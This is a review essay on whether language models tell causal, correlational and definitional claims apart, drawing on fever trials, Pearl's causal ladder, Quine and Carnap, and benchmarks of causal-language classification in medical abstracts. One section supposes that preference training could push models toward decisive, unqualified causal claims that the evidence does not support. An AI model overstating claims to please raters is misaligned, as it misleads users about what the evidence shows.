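# Can language models tell causal, correlational and definitional claims apart in their own outputs?

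## Kinds of claim, and four ways a model could tell them apart

A large language model is a computer program that, after training on a very large body of human writing, generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its answers to questions about medicine, law, science and household matters consist largely of assertions. An assertion may state a cause, a statistical pattern, the meaning of a word, or where a convention draws a line. These kinds of assertion are called claim types. English marks them only loosely, and a model can express all of them in the same plain declarative form. Researchers have mostly studied separate parts of the question of whether models distinguish claim types in their own writing, drawing on linguistics, causal inference and research into models' inner workings.

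The distinction matters in practice, since a pattern good enough for forecasting may be a poor guide to treatment. It is also separate from confidence, because a speaker can be quite sure of a correlation but doubtful about a cause.

### Fever as a running example

"A fever is a raised body temperature" is a definitional claim. It is true because of what its words mean, so nobody needs to examine patients to check it. The truth of an empirical claim depends on how the world is, so checking it requires observation.

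"Fever after a stroke goes with worse recovery" is an empirical claim, specifically a correlational one. It means that two things occur together, and it leaves open what would happen if somebody changed one of them. Tseng, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Early fever in patients with primary intracerebral hemorrhage*, reported such an association in patients with bleeding in the brain. "Bringing the fever down would improve recovery" is a causal claim, meaning that changing one thing would change another, and the association does not establish it. A confounder, a third factor that influences both, could produce the same pattern. A severe injury or an infection, for example, might raise the temperature and also slow recovery. *Effect of extended intravenous diclofenac infusions on brain tissue oxygenation in patients*, a study of a fever-reducing drug after acute brain injury, mentions infection,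 inflammation, blood flow and metabolic demand as things that a fever may partly reflect.

In this case, trials have tested the causal claim. *Fever Prevention in Patients With Acute Vascular Brain Injury*, by Greer, Helbok and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of fever prevention that enrolled 686 of a planned 1,176 critically ill stroke patients. Prevention reduced fever, but the Neurocritical Care Society's *Intrepid Trial Results* reports that the groups did not differ in how well patients functioned at 3, 6 or 12 months. *Impact of fever prevention on acute cerebrovascular injury outcomes*, by Violeta Rodrigues de Matos, Menegaz de Almeida and colleagues, pooled nine trials with 9,687 patients and found a small advantage for prevention (45% against 42%), with a confidence interval that only just excluded no effect. The two claims therefore differ greatly in warrant, the support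 that the available evidence gives them. The correlational claim is fairly secure and the causal one is still in dispute, although both concern the same patients and the same two variables.

"Flu causes fever" is a causal claim that few would dispute. Softened to "flu may cause fever" it becomes a conditional causal claim, and it remains causal, since "may" lowers its force without turning it into a remark about co-occurrence. (It is also a generic, a general sentence with no "all" or "most" in it.)

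A mechanistic claim adds the steps that produce the effect. In fever, roughly, infection sets off inflammation, and cells lining the brain's blood vessels respond by making a signalling molecule called prostaglandin E2. This molecule acts through EP3 receptors on neurons in the preoptic hypothalamus, a region that regulates temperature, and the body warms up. Each step is itself a causal claim, and experimenters can disrupt or restore the step. *EP3 is the only prostaglandin E receptor required for lipopolysaccharide-induced fever* reports that mice without EP3 have much weaker fevers, and *Neural Mechanisms of Inflammation-Induced Fever* describes animals that could not develop a fever until researchers restored prostaglandin production in the preoptic area.

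A mechanistic claim can be wrong in more ways than a plain causal one. Some earlier experiments implicated other receptors, EP1 and EP4. Blomqvist (2024), in *Prostaglandin E2 production in the brainstem parabrachial nucleus facilitates the febrile response*, discusses new evidence that prostaglandin E2 also acts in the brainstem, which would help explain why the body does not sweat the fever away. None of this affects the claim that flu causes fever. A model that gives the right cause and a wrong pathway has made one warranted and one unwarranted claim, quite possibly in the same sentence.

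A framework-dependent claim is true under one set of conventions, definitions or standards and possibly false under another. "37.8 °C is a fever" is true on a ward that sets the threshold at 37.5 °C and false on one that sets it at 38 °C. *Beyond Control*, an observational study of patients with bleeding around the brain, notes that definitions of fever vary between studies. In the stroke trial reported in *The effects of prophylactic use of paracetamol on body temperature*, paracetamol lowered the average temperature at 24 hours by 0.1 °C, while the share of patients with a fever or a "subfebrile" temperature fell from 15.8% to 8.3%. Unlike the average, the percentages depend on the chosen cut-offs, so a summary that gives only the percentages relies on a convention as well as reporting a finding.

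Even the definitional sentence is less straightforward than it looks. *An Ambiguous Role for Fever in Worsening Outcome After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (Liddle, Dirks and colleagues, 2022) defines fever as a rise in the set point at which the body regulates its temperature. By that definition, a runner who overheats on a hot day has a raised temperature but no fever.

### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

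Mathematically, a correlational claim is about P(Y|X), the probability of Y among cases where X holds, while a causal claim is about P(Y|do(X)), the probability of Y if someone intervenes to make X hold. The two probabilities can differ a lot, as a small invented population can show.

Take 500 smokers, of whom 400 drink coffee, and 500 non-smokers, of whom 100 do. Suppose that the risk of cancer is 10% for smokers and 1% for non-smokers, whatever they drink. The expected numbers are these:

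| | Coffee drinkers | Cancers among them | Non-drinkers | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| Non-smokers | 100 | 1 | 400 | 4 |
| Total | 500 | 41 (8.2%) | 500 | 14 (2.8%) |

Coffee drinkers in this example have nearly three times the cancer rate of non-drinkers, so "Coffee drinkers get more cancer" is true, and an insurer could make money from it. If all 1,000 people drank coffee, the smokers would still have 50 cancers between them and the non-smokers 5, a rate of 5.5%. The rate would be the same if nobody drank coffee, so "Coffee causes cancer" is false.

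The gap comes from the weights. Among coffee drinkers 80% smoke, so observation gives

P(cancer | coffee) = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%.

An order to drink coffee turns nobody into a smoker. The weights are then those of the whole population:

P(cancer | do(coffee)) = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the do-notation, arranges such questions in three levels in a short note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*. At the level of association, we ask what seeing X tells us about Y. Sales records are enough to show, for example, that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. At the level of intervention, we ask what would happen if we did X, such as doubling a price. Past sales alone cannot settle this, because customers may behave differently once the price changes. At the level of counterfactuals, we ask what would have happened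 if things had gone differently, given what did happen. We might ask whether my headache stopped because I took aspirin, and courts ask this kind of question when they decide whether an injury would have occurred without the defendant's act.

An answer at a higher level can supply answers at lower levels, but not the reverse. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues prove a general version of this in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020). They start from a structural causal model, which has four parts: background variables U, determined by factors outside the model; variables V, which the model explains; a function for each explained variable, v ← f(pa, u), which sets its value from its direct causes pa and its background factors u; and a probability distribution over U. In the coffee population, smoking depends only on background factors, coffee depends on smoking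 and taste, and cancer depends on smoking and luck. An intervention on coffee replaces the function for coffee with a fixed value. The functions for smoking and cancer stay the same, so the cancer rate does not change.

Their theorem is that data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined, where "almost always" has a precise measure-theoretic sense. The coffee data illustrate why. Suppose that coffee leads people to smoke, rather than the reverse, so that 80% of coffee drinkers and 20% of other people take up smoking. Every cell of the table would stay the same. Yet in this second population, making everyone drink coffee would raise the cancer rate to 8.2%, and banning coffee would lower it to 2.8%. Surveying a million people with the same proportions would not help us choose between the two explanations. An experiment would help, as would prior knowledge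 of which way the influence runs. Much of the work of Bareinboim and colleagues examines how far partial knowledge of that kind allows us to infer the effects of interventions from observational data.

Even an experiment can leave open the counterfactual question of whether a particular patient would have recovered under the other treatment. Suppose that 40 in 100 patients recover with cooling and 40 in 100 without it. Cooling may have done nothing for anyone, or it may have helped some patients and harmed equally many others, and the trial result would be the same either way.

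Correlational claims belong to the level of association, and general causal claims belong to the level of intervention. A causal claim about a single case, such as "the flu caused this child's fever", is counterfactual. Definitional claims have no place on the ladder. On the everyday definition, a fever is a raised temperature, so the two are the same thing and one cannot cause the other.

### Truth by definition and truth by observation

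Philosophers call definitional truths analytic and the rest synthetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) introduces the contrast with "all pediatricians are doctors" and "all pediatricians are rich". Anyone who knows the words can see that the first sentence is true, but checking the second requires evidence about how much money pediatricians have. Firm belief alone doesn't make a sentence definitional. People won't give up the belief that there have been black dogs, but they can easily imagine a world without any. It is much harder to make sense of a pediatrician who is not a doctor.

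The logician Gottlob Frege's procedure for such cases is to replace the defined word with its definition and see whether the result is a truth of logic. "A fever is a raised body temperature" becomes "a raised body temperature is a raised body temperature", which is true whatever the words refer to. "Flu causes fever" becomes "flu causes a raised body temperature", which is not a truth of logic.

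The procedure assumes that we know which expressions mean the same, an assumption Quine (1951) attacked in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. A dictionary can't settle the question, because a lexicographer only records how people already use words. Two expressions also aren't shown to be synonymous by the fact that one can replace the other without turning a truth into a falsehood. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same animals, and they would then pass this test in a language without words like "necessarily", though they differ in meaning. Adding "necessarily" rules the pair out, but Quine held that we understand the word, in the sense the test requires, only if we already know what "analytic" means, which makes the explanation close to circular. He did not know whether "everything green is extended" (takes up space) was analytic, and he blamed the notion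 of analyticity for this, not his understanding of "green" or "extended".

He also argued more broadly that observations test a whole body of beliefs, never one sentence alone. When an observation conflicts with those beliefs, people can choose which one to give up. They can keep any sentence if they change enough of the others, and no sentence is immune to revision. The definition of fever in terms of a set point is a modest example. It arguably relies on a picture of the brain as a thermostat, which *Parental management of childhood fever and associated factors* calls unhelpful because the body has different temperatures at different sites and perhaps several independent control loops. If physiologists dropped the set point altogether, they would presumably rewrite the definition, and they would do so because of what they had observed.

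Rudolf Carnap, whose work was one of Quine's main targets, thought that people set up the distinction themselves. His *Empiricism, semantics, and ontology* separates questions that arise inside a linguistic framework, a system of expressions with rules for their use, from the question of whether to adopt the framework. Inside the framework of numbers, the rules determine the answer to "is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" Whether to adopt a framework is a practical decision. Facts can inform it by showing how efficient and fruitful the framework would be, but they do not make the framework true. Carnap was concerned with what exists, but his division also fits the thermometer example well. Once a ward has adopted 38 °C as its threshold, "37.8 °C is a fever" is false by the ward's rules alone. Whether 38 °C is a good threshold depends on what the staff want it for.

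On this view the same sentence can be definitional in one framework and empirical in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carnap vs. Quine on the Analytic-Synthetic Distinction* gives the analogy of calculus textbooks, where one defines continuity by condition A and proves that condition B is equivalent, while another does the reverse. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) gives a more everyday example. "No mammals live in water" is a false empirical claim as we use the word "mammal", but it could be a definitional rule if a community decided to use the word so as to exclude whales.

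The two philosophers were partly arguing about different things. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article concludes that the criticism has some force for existing natural languages but does not apply to the particular artificial languages that Carnap built, where he could stipulate which sentences were analytic. Language models write mostly in natural language, so the difficulty applies to them. Still, the criticism hardly shows that the distinction is empty. Ordinary speakers agree about "pediatricians are doctors" and about new examples they haven't been coached on, and something must explain that agreement.

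### Sentences without an agreed label

Testing a model on claim types requires an answer key, but people disagree about how to classify some sentences. "Cats are animals" looks definitional, but Hilary Putnam suggested that we might give it up if we discovered that cats were robots controlled from Mars. Jerrold Katz disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analyticity and Chomskyan Linguistics* suggests that both could be right, because the meaning stored in a speaker's head might include "animal" and people might still override it after a surprising discovery. A similar dispute arose in 2001, when an Ontario court considered whether the law could restrict marriage to heterosexual couples. The two sides filed statements from philosophers who disagreed about whether the restriction was part of what "marriage" meant.

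Describing how people recognise a thing also doesn't necessarily make a sentence definitional. At one time doctors could probably identify polio only by its standard symptoms, such as paralysis, but "all polio cases involve paralysis" was never true by definition. Builders of medical vocabularies face a related problem each time they issue a new version. Fabry, Barton and Ethier (2025), in *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units*, point out that these builders must separate what fixes a term's identity from what they can revise without turning it into a different term.

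Testing is still possible, but disputed labels limit what a score can mean. If one label in ten is open to dispute, a model that scores 90% may have made real errors or may have disagreed only with the disputed labels. It seems better to measure accuracy on the clear cases and treat contested sentences separately, perhaps by testing whether the model recognises them as contested. For framework-dependent claims, the tester can supply the framework. For example, "Is 37.8 °C a fever?" has no single answer unless the question gives a threshold, such as the 38 °C used on a particular ward.

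### Four separate abilities

"Telling claims apart" could mean at least four things, and a model might manage some of them and fail at others.

Labelling a given sentence is the easiest of the four to test. The experimenter gives the model a sentence, such as "fever after a stroke goes with worse recovery", and asks whether it is causal or correlational. The correct label doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so "coffee causes cancer" is a causal claim even if it is false. A model could do well by attending to a few words such as "causes" and "goes with".

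Writing claims no stronger than their warrant takes more than the ability to sort sentences by type. Given the results of the fever-prevention trial, a model has to work out what they support and then choose wording that claims no more. It might overstate them by writing "Preventing fever improves recovery after a stroke", even if it would correctly label that sentence as causal when asked. A model can also be unable to sort sentences and still rarely overstate a finding, because it copies the careful phrasing of its source or habitually writes "is associated with". That second habit would also lead it to understate the claim that flu causes fever.

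A model can also report the type of its own claim when a user asks, "Do you mean that one causes the other?" Often this is just labelling again, because the model can classify its earlier sentence in the conversation as it would anyone else's. The report becomes informative when the wording is ambiguous. "Fever worsens the outlook after a stroke" can mean that fever harms the patient or only that it predicts a worse outcome. If the model replies that it meant only the prediction, a tester can compare this with its other answers, such as whether cooling the patient would help. Consistent answers would be some evidence that the report describes how the model treats the claim, though the model could also just be making each new answer fit the last.

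The remaining ability is to encode the type internally, whatever the model writes. As a model processes text, each layer holds a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. This list is the token's hidden state at that layer. To test whether hidden states encode claim type, researchers run many labelled sentences through the model, record the hidden states and train a linear probe on them, leaving the model unchanged. The probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and picks a label according to whether the total exceeds a threshold. If it then classifies new sentences correctly, something in the hidden states correlates with claim type, but it may be trivial. For example, a probe trained on sentences with and without the word "causes" may have learned only to detect that word. A better test uses sentences that share a form but differ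 in type, such as "a fever is a raised body temperature" and "a fever is a useful defence". Even success on this test is only correlational evidence. To find out whether the model uses the information when it writes, researchers have to change the hidden state and check whether the output changes with it.

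## Can the difference be learned from text at all? The theoretical arguments

Language models are trained mostly by predicting the next token in text that people have already written, and they run no experiments in the process. Some researchers conclude that this training cannot teach a model to tell causes from correlations because, as Bareinboim and colleagues proved, observational data alone almost never determine what an intervention would do. Others reply that text is an unusual kind of observational data, since much of it describes experiments and their results.

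### The argument from observational data

Chang (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, puts the negative case most compactly. Chang's claim is that a model trained on an observational corpus cannot reliably compute P(Y|do(X)) for causal structures that the corpus does not explicitly represent. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Training minimises −Σ log P(next token | preceding tokens), a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually came next.
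2. A model that does this well has learned the conditional probabilities of its corpus.
3. The corpus is observational, so these probabilities have the form P(Y|X), and nothing in the penalty separates them from P(Y|do(X)).
4. P(Y|X) does not determine P(Y|do(X)), by the theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues.

Chang calls the resulting error "rung collapse", after the rungs of Pearl's ladder. The model answers a question about intervention by reasoning about association. In Chang's example, a model concludes that red shelves make packages fall, when the shelves are merely near a busy loading dock.

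The argument depends mainly on its third step. The probabilities in the first two steps concern tokens, but X and Y in the third are shelves and falling packages. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "When the manager moved the red shelves away from the dock, packages stopped falling." A model that predicts the last three words is predicting the result of an intervention, even though it only reads about it. Chang's proposition exempts structures that the corpus "explicitly" represents. That could mean only causal facts that somebody has stated outright, or it could include anything a reader could work out from the experiments described, in which case the proposition doesn't rule out much.

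Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, argue from word order instead. A language model conditions each word on all the words before it, while a causal graph conditions each variable only on its direct causes. In "because it rained, the ground is wet, causing people to walk carefully", rain affects walking only through the wet ground, but the model still conditions on the rain when it predicts the words about walking. This argument seems fairly weak, because the chain rule of probability lets us factor any joint distribution in any order. A model can therefore still learn that the rain makes no further difference once the ground is wet, although nothing built into it favors causal structure.

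The claim about the training penalty is better supported when the data really are observational. In *CausalNTP*, Arpit (2026) built an artificial world of variables linked by a fixed causal graph. Each variable's direct causes determine its value, and the sign of that value then flips with a small probability, such as 10%. A transformer (the type of network behind current language models) reads variables and their values in sequence and predicts each value. Arpit proved that when a variable's effects appear before it in the sequence, the best possible predictor uses them as well as the causes. The effects depend on the variable's value after any flip, so they contain information about the flip that the causes lack. Using them lowers the training loss but makes the predictor worse at recovering the value that the causes alone would have produced. Transformers trained on the task did the same.

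This is sensible prediction, like inferring flu from a fever. It becomes a mistake if the model applies the same inference to interventions and expects lowering a patient's temperature to cure the flu. But Arpit's training sequences record no interventions, so the theorem leaves open what a model would learn from text that does. The evidence in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) is compatible with Arpit's theorem, although the title seems to contradict it. The paper's experiments shift a transformer's inputs and measure how its predictions change. This shows which inputs the model relies on, and those can include effects of what it is predicting.

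*Do-PFN* (2025), which presents a model pre-trained to predict outcomes under interventions, notes that data can narrow the range of possible effects even when it can't determine the exact effect.

### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, start from the same theorem but point out that it applies only to people who have data and no causal assumptions, while text can contain causal assumptions. We can learn that altitude affects temperature by measuring both on many mountains or by reading an encyclopedia article, and language models learn it the second way.

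Their illustration uses the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which wealth presumably explains. In a simplified version, three fair coins stand for wealth, a taste for chocolate and a talent for research. A country eats a lot of chocolate if the wealth and taste coins both land heads, and has many laureates if the wealth and talent coins do. The probabilities are then:

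P(many laureates | much chocolate) = 1/2

P(many laureates | do(much chocolate)) = 1/4

As with the coffee data, the second number cannot be worked out from the first using the figures alone. A reader who has also seen the sentence "wealth explains both" can work it out, because the sentence means that chocolate has no influence of its own. Zečević and colleagues use the term "meta" model for a causal model whose variables are facts about another causal model. A language model predicts statements of such facts as it predicts any other text.

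"Causal Parrots" conjectures that a model answers a causal question correctly only if the fact was in its training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training error. Chang credits the paper with a formal proof that such training cannot implement interventions, but the paper offers only a conjecture, and it describes two of the three things needed for a proof as infeasible or extremely hard to check.

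Text clearly contains causal facts, and models clearly repeat them. The word "only" in the thesis adds the claim that models do nothing else with these facts, such as combining two of them into a third. The general reasons that Zečević and colleagues give for thinking models non-causal do not establish this. Models learn from text rather than measurements, but a medical student also learns most of what she knows from text. Models contain no explicit causal equations, but this does not rule out implicit ones. The theorem is a much weaker objection once the text supplies causal assumptions, which was the point of the loophole.

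The thesis is also hard to refute. When GPT-4 solved chain questions ("if A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?") that earlier models had failed, Zečević and colleagues suggested that the questions might have leaked into its training data, though they called this speculation. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) makes the milder and more testable argument that training text covers mainly the "factual" region of possible questions, so models get little practice at noticing when a question changes the facts and reasoning from the changed facts. Better training data could provide that practice.

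### What text adds to observation

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the fullest reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They write, "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." Experimental data are still experimental when somebody reads about them instead of collecting them.

To test the idea, the researchers trained a small agent purely by imitation, on records of an expert working with systems of five variables, A to E. In each record, the expert first set every variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to push one chosen variable as high as possible. The causal links differed between records, but D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then gave the agent new systems in which the strongest influence on E ran through D. When its goal was to raise E, the agent ran its own experiments and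 came close to the best possible result. Its choices were closer to the optimal strategy than to simple rules of thumb or strategies based on correlations. It had learned a procedure for finding causes rather than a list of known causes.

The agent still had to intervene in the new system at test time, and watching it was not enough. A chatbot answering a question about a published study usually cannot intervene, though the researchers who ran the study may already have done so.

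Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-token prediction. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object was correct. After four worked examples in which only two of these features mattered, it could handle cases in which the third did, provided that the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. In a related experiment with agents, the correct object in training always stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agents could not tell from the objects alone which feature mattered. Agents that had also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when no object stood out in all three.

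Ordinary scientific prose may provide a similar signal. Suppose half the abstracts in a corpus report randomized trials and half report surveys. Researchers write that a treatment "reduced" a disease in 90% of the trial abstracts and 20% of the survey abstracts, and that it "was associated with" less disease in the rest. A model that ignores study design does best by giving "reduced" a 55% probability in every abstract, for an average loss of about 0.99 bits on this choice of words. A model that uses study design can lower that loss to about 0.60 bits. Training therefore favors a model that distinguishes trials from surveys.

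Cooper and Velasquez (2026) argue in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* that models absorb the patterns of causal language in scientific text, and that these patterns follow real causal structure because the text's writers understood it. They say this gives a model a useful starting point, but deny that it makes the model a correct or complete causal reasoner.

### Learning what people call causal, and judging a new case

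One survey in five in the imaginary corpus uses "reduced" in its conclusion, though its design does not support a causal claim. The model that best predicts the corpus will copy this habit. Next-token training rewards a model for writing as authors do, so its wording fits the evidence only as far as the authors were careful. Chang suspects this is why most of the hardest cases in tests of rung collapse came from history, since historians often present a single cause as fact.

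Learning which claims people call causal is therefore different from learning to judge what new evidence supports. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, separated stated from inferred causes by fine-tuning Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, on sentences such as "event1 preceded event2". The events were invented, so the model could not have read the causal answers anywhere. When the training sentences always mentioned X first, the model chose "X causes Y" in 93% of cases but the equivalent "Y is caused by X" in only 2%, because it had learned the order of mention. Once the researchers mixed that order, the model inferred that X caused Y because X happened earlier. It could rule out some causes, but it struggled to infer a cause from "if X had not happened, Y would not have happened", and larger versions did no better.

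These results favour the parrots thesis for facts that a model learns during training. We can infer less from them about a model that has the evidence in its prompt, because Joshi and colleagues deliberately left the evidence out.

Rules may be easier to learn than unstated facts. In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a 67-million-parameter transformer on items such as "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes." After training on chains of three to six variables, it generalised well to chains of seven to fifteen. It also handled branching graphs if some of the training chains had reversed arrows. Recitation cannot explain success on new graphs, so the result counts against the parrots thesis that models only recite. However, the training scored only the final yes or no, unlike ordinary next-token training.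 The premises also stated what causes what, so the model learned to draw conclusions from causal claims but not to judge the evidence for them.

The impossibility arguments do not directly apply to that judgement either. They concern the effect itself, P(Y|do(X)), which observation leaves undetermined. A model can write "is associated with" without knowing the effect. It has to notice that the evidence came from a survey and that nobody has ruled out confounders, and a study's text often contains both facts. Similarly, a statistician who has only the coffee data can't say whether coffee causes cancer, but she can say that the data don't show that it does. So even if Chang's proposition is entirely right, a model could distinguish its causal claims from its correlational ones, though it would have to answer "unknown" more often.

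### How later training could hide the distinction

A model might learn the distinction and then stop expressing it. After next-token training, developers usually train a model further to produce the kinds of answers preferred by people, or by a second model that imitates their ratings. If raters prefer "Coffee raises the risk of cancer" to "Coffee drinkers get more cancer, but smoking may explain it" because it is more decisive, this training would favour unqualified causal wording whatever the evidence.

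In one common form of preference training, the ideal result is a model whose probability of giving each answer is the old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model originally gave a flat causal answer 95% of the time after reading about a trial and 30% of the time after reading about a survey. If raters' preference for decisiveness adds 2β to that answer's reward in both cases, the probabilities rise to about 99% and 76%. The model still makes the causal claim more often after a trial than after a survey, but it now does so most of the time in both cases.

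The assumption about raters could be wrong, since raters with statistical training might mark the flat answer down. Chang observed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often listed missing causal conditions where other models simply agreed. Chang suggested that its training had penalised unsupported causal claims, but did not know how Anthropic had trained it.

Chang also worries that ratings score the answer and not the reasoning behind it. A model that reaches the right verdict through a bad causal inference gets the same rating as one that reasoned well, and the training strengthens the bad inference. This would damage the model's judgement, whereas a preference for decisive answers might change only its wording.

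### What the arguments predict

If the parrots thesis is right, a model's accuracy should depend on how often the fact appears in the training text. Models should do well on smoking and cancer but badly on invented variables and on findings published after their training ended, even when the prompt describes the evidence in full.

Rung collapse implies that models should mistake associations for the effects of interventions, and that training on more text of the same kind should not fix this. Naming the confounder in the question should help, because it makes the causal structure explicit. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that explanations in the prompt, or a chance to experiment, should also help.

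If the argument from causal language is right, models will sort sentences by type of claim well and will match their own wording to study design about as carefully as researchers in the field do. The most informative test uses a study whose wording and design conflict, such as a survey that says "reduced". A model would tend to repeat that word if it has learned only how people write, but would weaken it if it judges what the evidence supports.

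If preference training suppresses qualifications, a model should make more unqualified causal claims after that training than before it. It should still classify those claims correctly when a user asks, and its hidden states should still separate well-supported causal claims from mere associations. If the hidden states did not separate the two before preference training, the model had no distinction for the training to suppress.

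## Sorting other people's sentences by causal wording

If models learn the causal language of scientific writing, they should at least recognise it in a sentence they are given. Most tests of this ability use the conclusions of medical abstracts, where a single verb often separates a causal claim from a correlational one.

### The four-label scheme

In *Detecting Causal Language Use in Science Findings*, Yu, Li and Wang (2019) set out the labels that most of these tests use. They took conclusion sentences from trials and observational studies of nutrition, diabetes, obesity, breast cancer and cholesterol in PubMed, a database of medical research.

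| Label | What the sentence states | Typical cues | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct causal | One variable changes another | "increase", "reduce", "lead to", "effective in" | 494 (16%) |
| Conditional causal | The same, with an element of doubt | Similar verbs with "may", "might", "appear to" | 213 (7%) |
| Correlational | Two variables go together | "associated with", "predictor", "at high risk of" | 998 (33%) |
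| None | Neither of these | | 1,356 (44%) |

The last group includes remarks about a study's limitations or how well a diagnostic test works. The total of 3,061 excludes 65 sentences that mixed several types. Two annotators first labelled the same 30 abstracts and agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.98 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). One of them then labelled the rest and took doubtful cases to the team.

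We can label a sentence by asking whether it relates two variables, whether it states that one changes the other, and whether it expresses doubt about that. One of the sentences reports that nutrition education for caregivers "improved child dietary diversity". It relates education to diet, "improved" states that education changed diet, and nothing signals doubt, so the sentence is direct causal. Another reports that taller men and men with more body fat "have an elevated risk" of dying from prostate cancer. It relates body size to death, but "have" doesn't state that size produces the risk, so the sentence is correlational.

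"Aspirin may cause stomach bleeding" is harder to classify. "Cause" describes a change and "may" seems to express doubt, so the sentence counts as conditional causal. But on a package leaflet, "may" usually means that bleeding happens to some people, which doctors don't doubt. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, count "can" plus a causal verb as direct causal. "Aspirin can cause stomach bleeding" therefore gets a stronger label than the "may" version, although most readers would probably take the two to mean the same thing.

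Other schemes define causal wording differently. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (2026) includes a prompt with only two labels, under which correlations, hypotheticals and reported claims ("studies show") all count as non-causal. Haber (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, treated causal wording as a matter of degree and estimated how strongly common linking phrases imply causality. A model's score on this task therefore partly measures how well its labels match one team's conventions.

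### Trained classifiers and their errors

The best classifier that Yu and colleagues trained was based on BioBERT, a small language model specialised in biomedical text, which reads sentences but does not write them. They trained it on four fifths of the sentences, tested it on the remaining fifth, and rotated the parts until it had classified every sentence. It agreed with the annotators 90% of the time:

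| Annotators' label | Classifier: correlational | Conditional causal | Direct causal | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational | 922 | 11 | 11 | 54 |
| Conditional causal | 5 | 182 | 9 | 17 |
| Direct causal | 13 | 14 | 424 | 43 |
| None | 65 | 23 | 39 | 1,229 |

Accuracy alone can mislead here, because a program that always answered "none" would be right 44% of the time. Researchers therefore often report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the classifier's uses of a label that are correct. BioBERT answered "conditional causal" 230 times and was right 182 times, a precision of 79%. Recall is the share of the sentences with that label that the classifier finds, here 182 of 213, or 85%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

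F1 = 2 × 0.79 × 0.85 / (0.79 + 0.85) = 0.82

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. BioBERT's macro-F1 was 0.88, while the program that always answers "none" would get about 0.15.

By Yu and colleagues' own counts, the classifier most often mixed up correlational claims and "none" (119 times), although they name direct causal and "none" (82 times) as the most common confusion. About four in five of its 304 errors involve "none", and only 24 confuse a direct causal claim with a correlational one. Its main difficulty was telling whether a sentence reported a relationship at all. For example, it could be misled by a remark that nurses' training in aromatherapy massage "is critical to achieving positive results", which the annotators read as an implication of the study and not as a finding. Some of the annotators' labels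 also look doubtful. They apparently counted a sentence calling excess weight and smoking "cause for caution" as causal, where the phrase only means a reason to be careful.

Wang and Yu later merged the conditional causal and correlational labels, citing research in which general readers often had trouble telling the two apart. The retrained classifier's macro-F1 of 0.89 was hardly an improvement, probably because BioBERT had already distinguished the two labels fairly well, confusing them only 16 times in the table. Merging may suit a study of what the public takes away from a conclusion, but it puts a causal claim such as "flu may cause fever" in the same class as "flu is associated with fever". Researchers have also used labels of this kind to study headlines written by language models.

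### General models on the same task

A general model usually gets only a prompt that defines the labels. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks*, Harris, Laurence and colleagues (2024) gave models 2,448 PubMed conclusion sentences to sort into the four classes. Accuracy ranged from 26% for Llama 3 8B to 64% for GPT-4 Turbo. If the labels were about as common in this sample as in the full set, several models were less accurate than if they had always answered "none".

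These scores look poor beside the 77% reached by a much simpler classifier that Yu and colleagues had also trained. It uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a sentence. It can hardly understand causation better than GPT-4 Turbo, but it had learned from more than two thousand labelled sentences how these annotators used their labels, which a short definition does not fully convey. When Harris and colleagues added seven worked examples to the prompt, most models gained more than ten percentage points. They also noticed that some of the reference labels in their datasets looked wrong.

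Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, tested whether models do better on sentences from their own training data. They used seven older open models with between 1.4 and 12 billion parameters. Six had been trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes the PubMed abstracts from which the original labelled sentences were taken. For comparison, the researchers collected sentences from abstracts published after the models' training had ended and labelled them with a classifier. GPT-4o-mini then wrote five paraphrases of each sentence, bringing the total to 18,366 sentences, of which scientists wrote only about one in six.

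Accuracy ranged from 17.5% for GPT-J to 32.8% for Qwen-7B, while random guessing among the four labels would give 25%. About 42% of the original sentences used were labeled "none", so a program that always gave that answer would have scored higher than even Qwen-7B. Conditional causal sentences were the hardest. Accuracy on them averaged 19%, compared with 31% on direct causal sentences. The sentences that models got wrong often contained hedges such as "may influence".

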